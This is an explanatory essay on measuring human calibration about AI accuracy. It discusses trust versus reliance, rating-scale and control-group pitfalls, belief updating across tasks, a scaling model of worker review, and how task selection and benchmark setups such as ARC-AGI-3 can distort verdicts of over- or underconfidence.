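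Even when a language model's confidence is moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones, the model must trade errors against withheld right answers. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the AUC for this separation is typically between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In the paper's simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.71 gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut that to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers.

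### Why trust, reliance and bets disagree

Many studies measure how much people say they trust a system, rather than their confidence or accuracy. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust questionnaire. Its scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and they predicted whether people intended to rely on it. But a high score isn't evidence that people overrate the system, because the system may deserve that trust.

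People also rely on systems they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students used AI heavily even though they said it made things up, reasoned shallowly and was weak at maths. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to asking. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites studies in which trust ratings closely matched behaviour and others in which the two differed so much that one team wrote of a "trust reliance paradox".

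Reliance on an AI can differ from trust in it because reliance also depends on the alternatives. Someone who thinks an AI is right 60% of the time should follow it if she would otherwise be guessing between two answers, but someone who thinks it is right 90% of the time should ignore it if he is right 95% of the time and can't tell who is mistaken when they disagree. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that two people can both rely on a system even if only one finds it trustworthy.

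Bets reflect motives other than confidence, even though they seem more serious than ratings because people can lose money. Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark (2014), in *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, had students predict red or black on a computer roulette wheel. In two experiments with 40 students each, they rated their confidence in each prediction, and the ratings didn't change reliably with the length of a winning or losing streak. In another, 39 students placed bets instead and bet more as their losing streaks grew longer, probably to win their money back. A researcher who took the bets as a measure of confidence would have concluded that losing made people more confident.

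A numerical prediction, such as "it will get 90 out of 100 right", is the easiest answer to compare with the actual result. But it doesn't show whether the person can spot the 10 failures she expects, or what she will do about them.

### The scale and the true value

The answer scale can make an illusion look larger than it is. In *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, people judged whether one event caused another when the two were unrelated. People whose scale started at zero gave higher ratings than people who could also answer that the first event prevented the second. This is partly the floor effect that Gino and colleagues described, since people who could give negative ratings often did. But people overrated the connection on both scales, so the scale explains only part of the illusion.

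People may also favour one answer when they are unsure. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024), in *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, measured this bias separately from people's ability to distinguish real control from coincidence. Participants gained points, lost points or saw no change, sometimes because of their actions and sometimes regardless of them. They then chose between "I did it" and "I didn't do it". They were right about 80% of the time but leaned towards "I did it", especially after gaining points. Training people to notice coincidences might not remove that tendency.

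Researchers also have to decide which value counts as the truth. When people in the experiment by Yon and colleagues claimed control of a dot that only happened to move as they did, they were wrong about the program but fairly accurate about what they had seen. Similarly, if an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who asks it ten questions has a 38% chance of seeing at least nine right answers. If she then says it is right 90% of the time, she overrates it, but she may have interpreted her evidence correctly.

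### What each comparison group controls for

A study of how much AI helps needs a comparison group that never uses it. Suppose doctors get 64 X-rays right without AI and 82 in a second session with it, a gain of 18. If other doctors improve from 64 to 70 with no AI in either session, practice accounts for six of the 18, and the gain from having the AI is 12. A no-AI group also controls for the effect of being watched and for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Experimental Assessment of Nocebo Effects and Nocebo Side Effects* gives the same reasons for including an untreated group in placebo research.

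This group doesn't control for the effect of expecting help, because its members know they have no AI. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* makes this point about treatments and adds that weaker comparison groups lead to larger apparent effects. A sham-AI group controls for that expectation. If doctors with a sham AI get 73 X-rays right, believing in the AI adds three correct diagnoses and its actual advice adds nine. This subtraction assumes that both groups believe equally strongly and that belief adds the same amount in each. In the sham-AI experiments described earlier, belief changed performance little or not at all.

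The right comparison depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to know what it would gain by giving doctors the AI should compare 82 with 70. A company that claims its algorithm is responsible for the gain should compare 82 with 73, the result with the sham. If the doctors think the AI gave them 20 extra correct diagnoses, they overestimate their actual gain of 12 by eight.

Researchers in other fields often leave these controls out. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* reviewed 19 studies of brain training for older adults. Only four measured participants' expectations, and ten had no comparison group doing a similar activity. Nine of those ten reported that the training worked. Even a comparison with people working without AI can mislead if participants withhold the tasks that suit AI best, as METR's programmers did.

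### Inferring one ability from another

People usually have to judge an AI on tasks they haven't seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected 18,972 examples of these judgments, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Each person estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again.

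For most random pairs of questions, people's second estimate was the same as their first. The researchers therefore searched for pairs that changed people's minds, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when this would happen, which it did with an AUC of 0.81. Its predictions suggested that people change their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

People made some reasonable but false inferences. After seeing Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, correctly track which positions soccer players had swapped, they became more confident that it could answer an almost identical question, but it couldn't.

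The researchers then compared eight models' real answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. GPT-4 matched those beliefs best when mistakes counted no more than successes, but worst when mistakes counted 99 times as much, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The paper concludes that people can become overconfident in more capable models when mistakes have serious consequences. But at the 99-to-1 weighting, the score is almost the same as people's average predicted doubt about the questions a model got wrong, so BERT predicted that people would be only one or two percentage points more confident in GPT-4's failures than in Alpaca's. All of these models are now obsolete, and nobody in this part of the study decided whether to use one.

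*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) did have people make that decision. Its 240 American participants used a simulated assistant for ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, in varying order. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel plans and 90% for pictures. For each item, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw both the correct answer and the AI's.

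Beliefs carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher that people estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since people knew they were using the same assistant, and an AI that does well at one task is often good at others. Carrying beliefs over was a mistake here because the researchers had set the accuracy for each task separately.

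Participants also changed their beliefs too slowly. By the researchers' standard, the belief should change after the t-th answer by

(result − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The result is 100 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong, and n₀ is the number of past answers that would carry as much weight as the person's starting belief. If n₀ is 9 and a person starts at 70%, one wrong answer should lower their belief by 70/10 = 7 points. In the experiment, people changed their beliefs about half as much as this rule prescribes. The researchers had calculated n₀ from each person's forecast of how a single right or wrong answer would change their belief, so people also changed their beliefs less than their own forecasts implied.

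When the researchers analyzed belief in the AI and self-confidence together, 10 points more belief in the AI raised the odds of handing it a question by about 21%, and 10 points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. So someone who judges the AI correctly may still rely on it too much or too little if she misjudges herself. In ordinary use, people may learn more slowly than they did here, because someone who ignores an AI's answer often never finds out whether it was right.

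### Misjudging how fast an AI improves

A person can know that a new model is bigger than the last one and still misjudge how much better it is at her work. Qi and Wang separate the two in their model of a worker who reviews an AI's output:

AI's success rate = 1 − e^(−αs)

Here s is the system's scale, measured as the logarithm of its size or computing power. The scaling factor, α, is how well scale turns into success on a particular task. The worker knows s but has to guess α. Her guess, α̂, determines how long she reviews each project. She overrates the AI if α̂ exceeds α.

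Each worker in the table again has 100 units of time and one unit of setup per project. The true α is 0.2. One worker knows this, another thinks it is 0.6, and a third thinks it is 0.1.

| Scale (s) | AI's true success rate | Rate the overrater believes | Successes: accurate worker | Successes: overrater | Successes: underrater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 18% | 45% | 35 | 27 | 35 |
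| 1.2 | 21% | 51% | 36 | 21 | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 70% | 40 | 33 | 39 |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 46 | 45 | 43 |

The overrater's successes fall at first as the AI improves, which is the scaling paradox described earlier. Her signed error is largest, at 38 points, at a scale of 3, but she loses only about one project there because even the accurate worker hardly reviews anything. At a scale of 1.2, her error is only 30 points, but she loses about 15 projects. A larger gap between belief and fact therefore doesn't always mean more lost projects. These results come from a theoretical model, and no experiment has tested whether workers behave this way.

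### Three ways to reach a false verdict

If researchers choose only tasks that an AI fails, people who judge its ability accurately will seem to overrate it. Suppose a user correctly believes that the X-ray system is right on 80% of the whole set, and researchers test her only on the 20 X-rays it gets wrong. Her signed error on this test will be +80 points. If they test her only on the X-rays it gets right, she will seem to underrate it by 20 points.

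A study with only a few failures can't measure discrimination well, so it makes sense to include extra ones, as Steyvers and colleagues did. Researchers can correct for the extra failures by weighting cases according to how common they are. If the true rate of right answers is 80% and a study uses 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones, counting each right answer four times restores the true rate. Rates of overreliance and underreliance don't need this correction, because researchers calculate overreliance only from wrong answers and underreliance only from right ones, but the chosen cases still have to be typical of each kind.

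Testing an AI with poor prompts or missing tools has a similar effect, because it lowers the score without changing people's beliefs. Even a sound test can give very different results depending on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the organization ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Someone who expected 85% would seem to overrate the model by about 15 points with the standard setup and to underrate it by 15 with the other.

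The standard setup is useful for comparing models on equal terms, but a study of people's beliefs should test the AI under the conditions those people have in mind. An expert's elaborate setup can also mislead if it gives a score that ordinary users could never get from the same model.

Comparing a current belief with an old score can also reverse the verdict. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all of the puzzles and that frontier models scored under 1%. Suppose someone in December 2026 thinks the best model would score 50% on the standard setup. Compared with the March figure, she overrates AI by at least 49 points. Compared with the 70.3% that ARC Prize reported for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, she underrates it by about 20. The apparent error combines her real error with eight months of progress:

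belief − old score = (belief − current score) + (current score − old score)

With an old score of 1%, this is −20 + 69 = +49. The reverse mistake is to compare people's March answers with a November score, which would make someone who was right in March appear to underrate AI by about 70 points.
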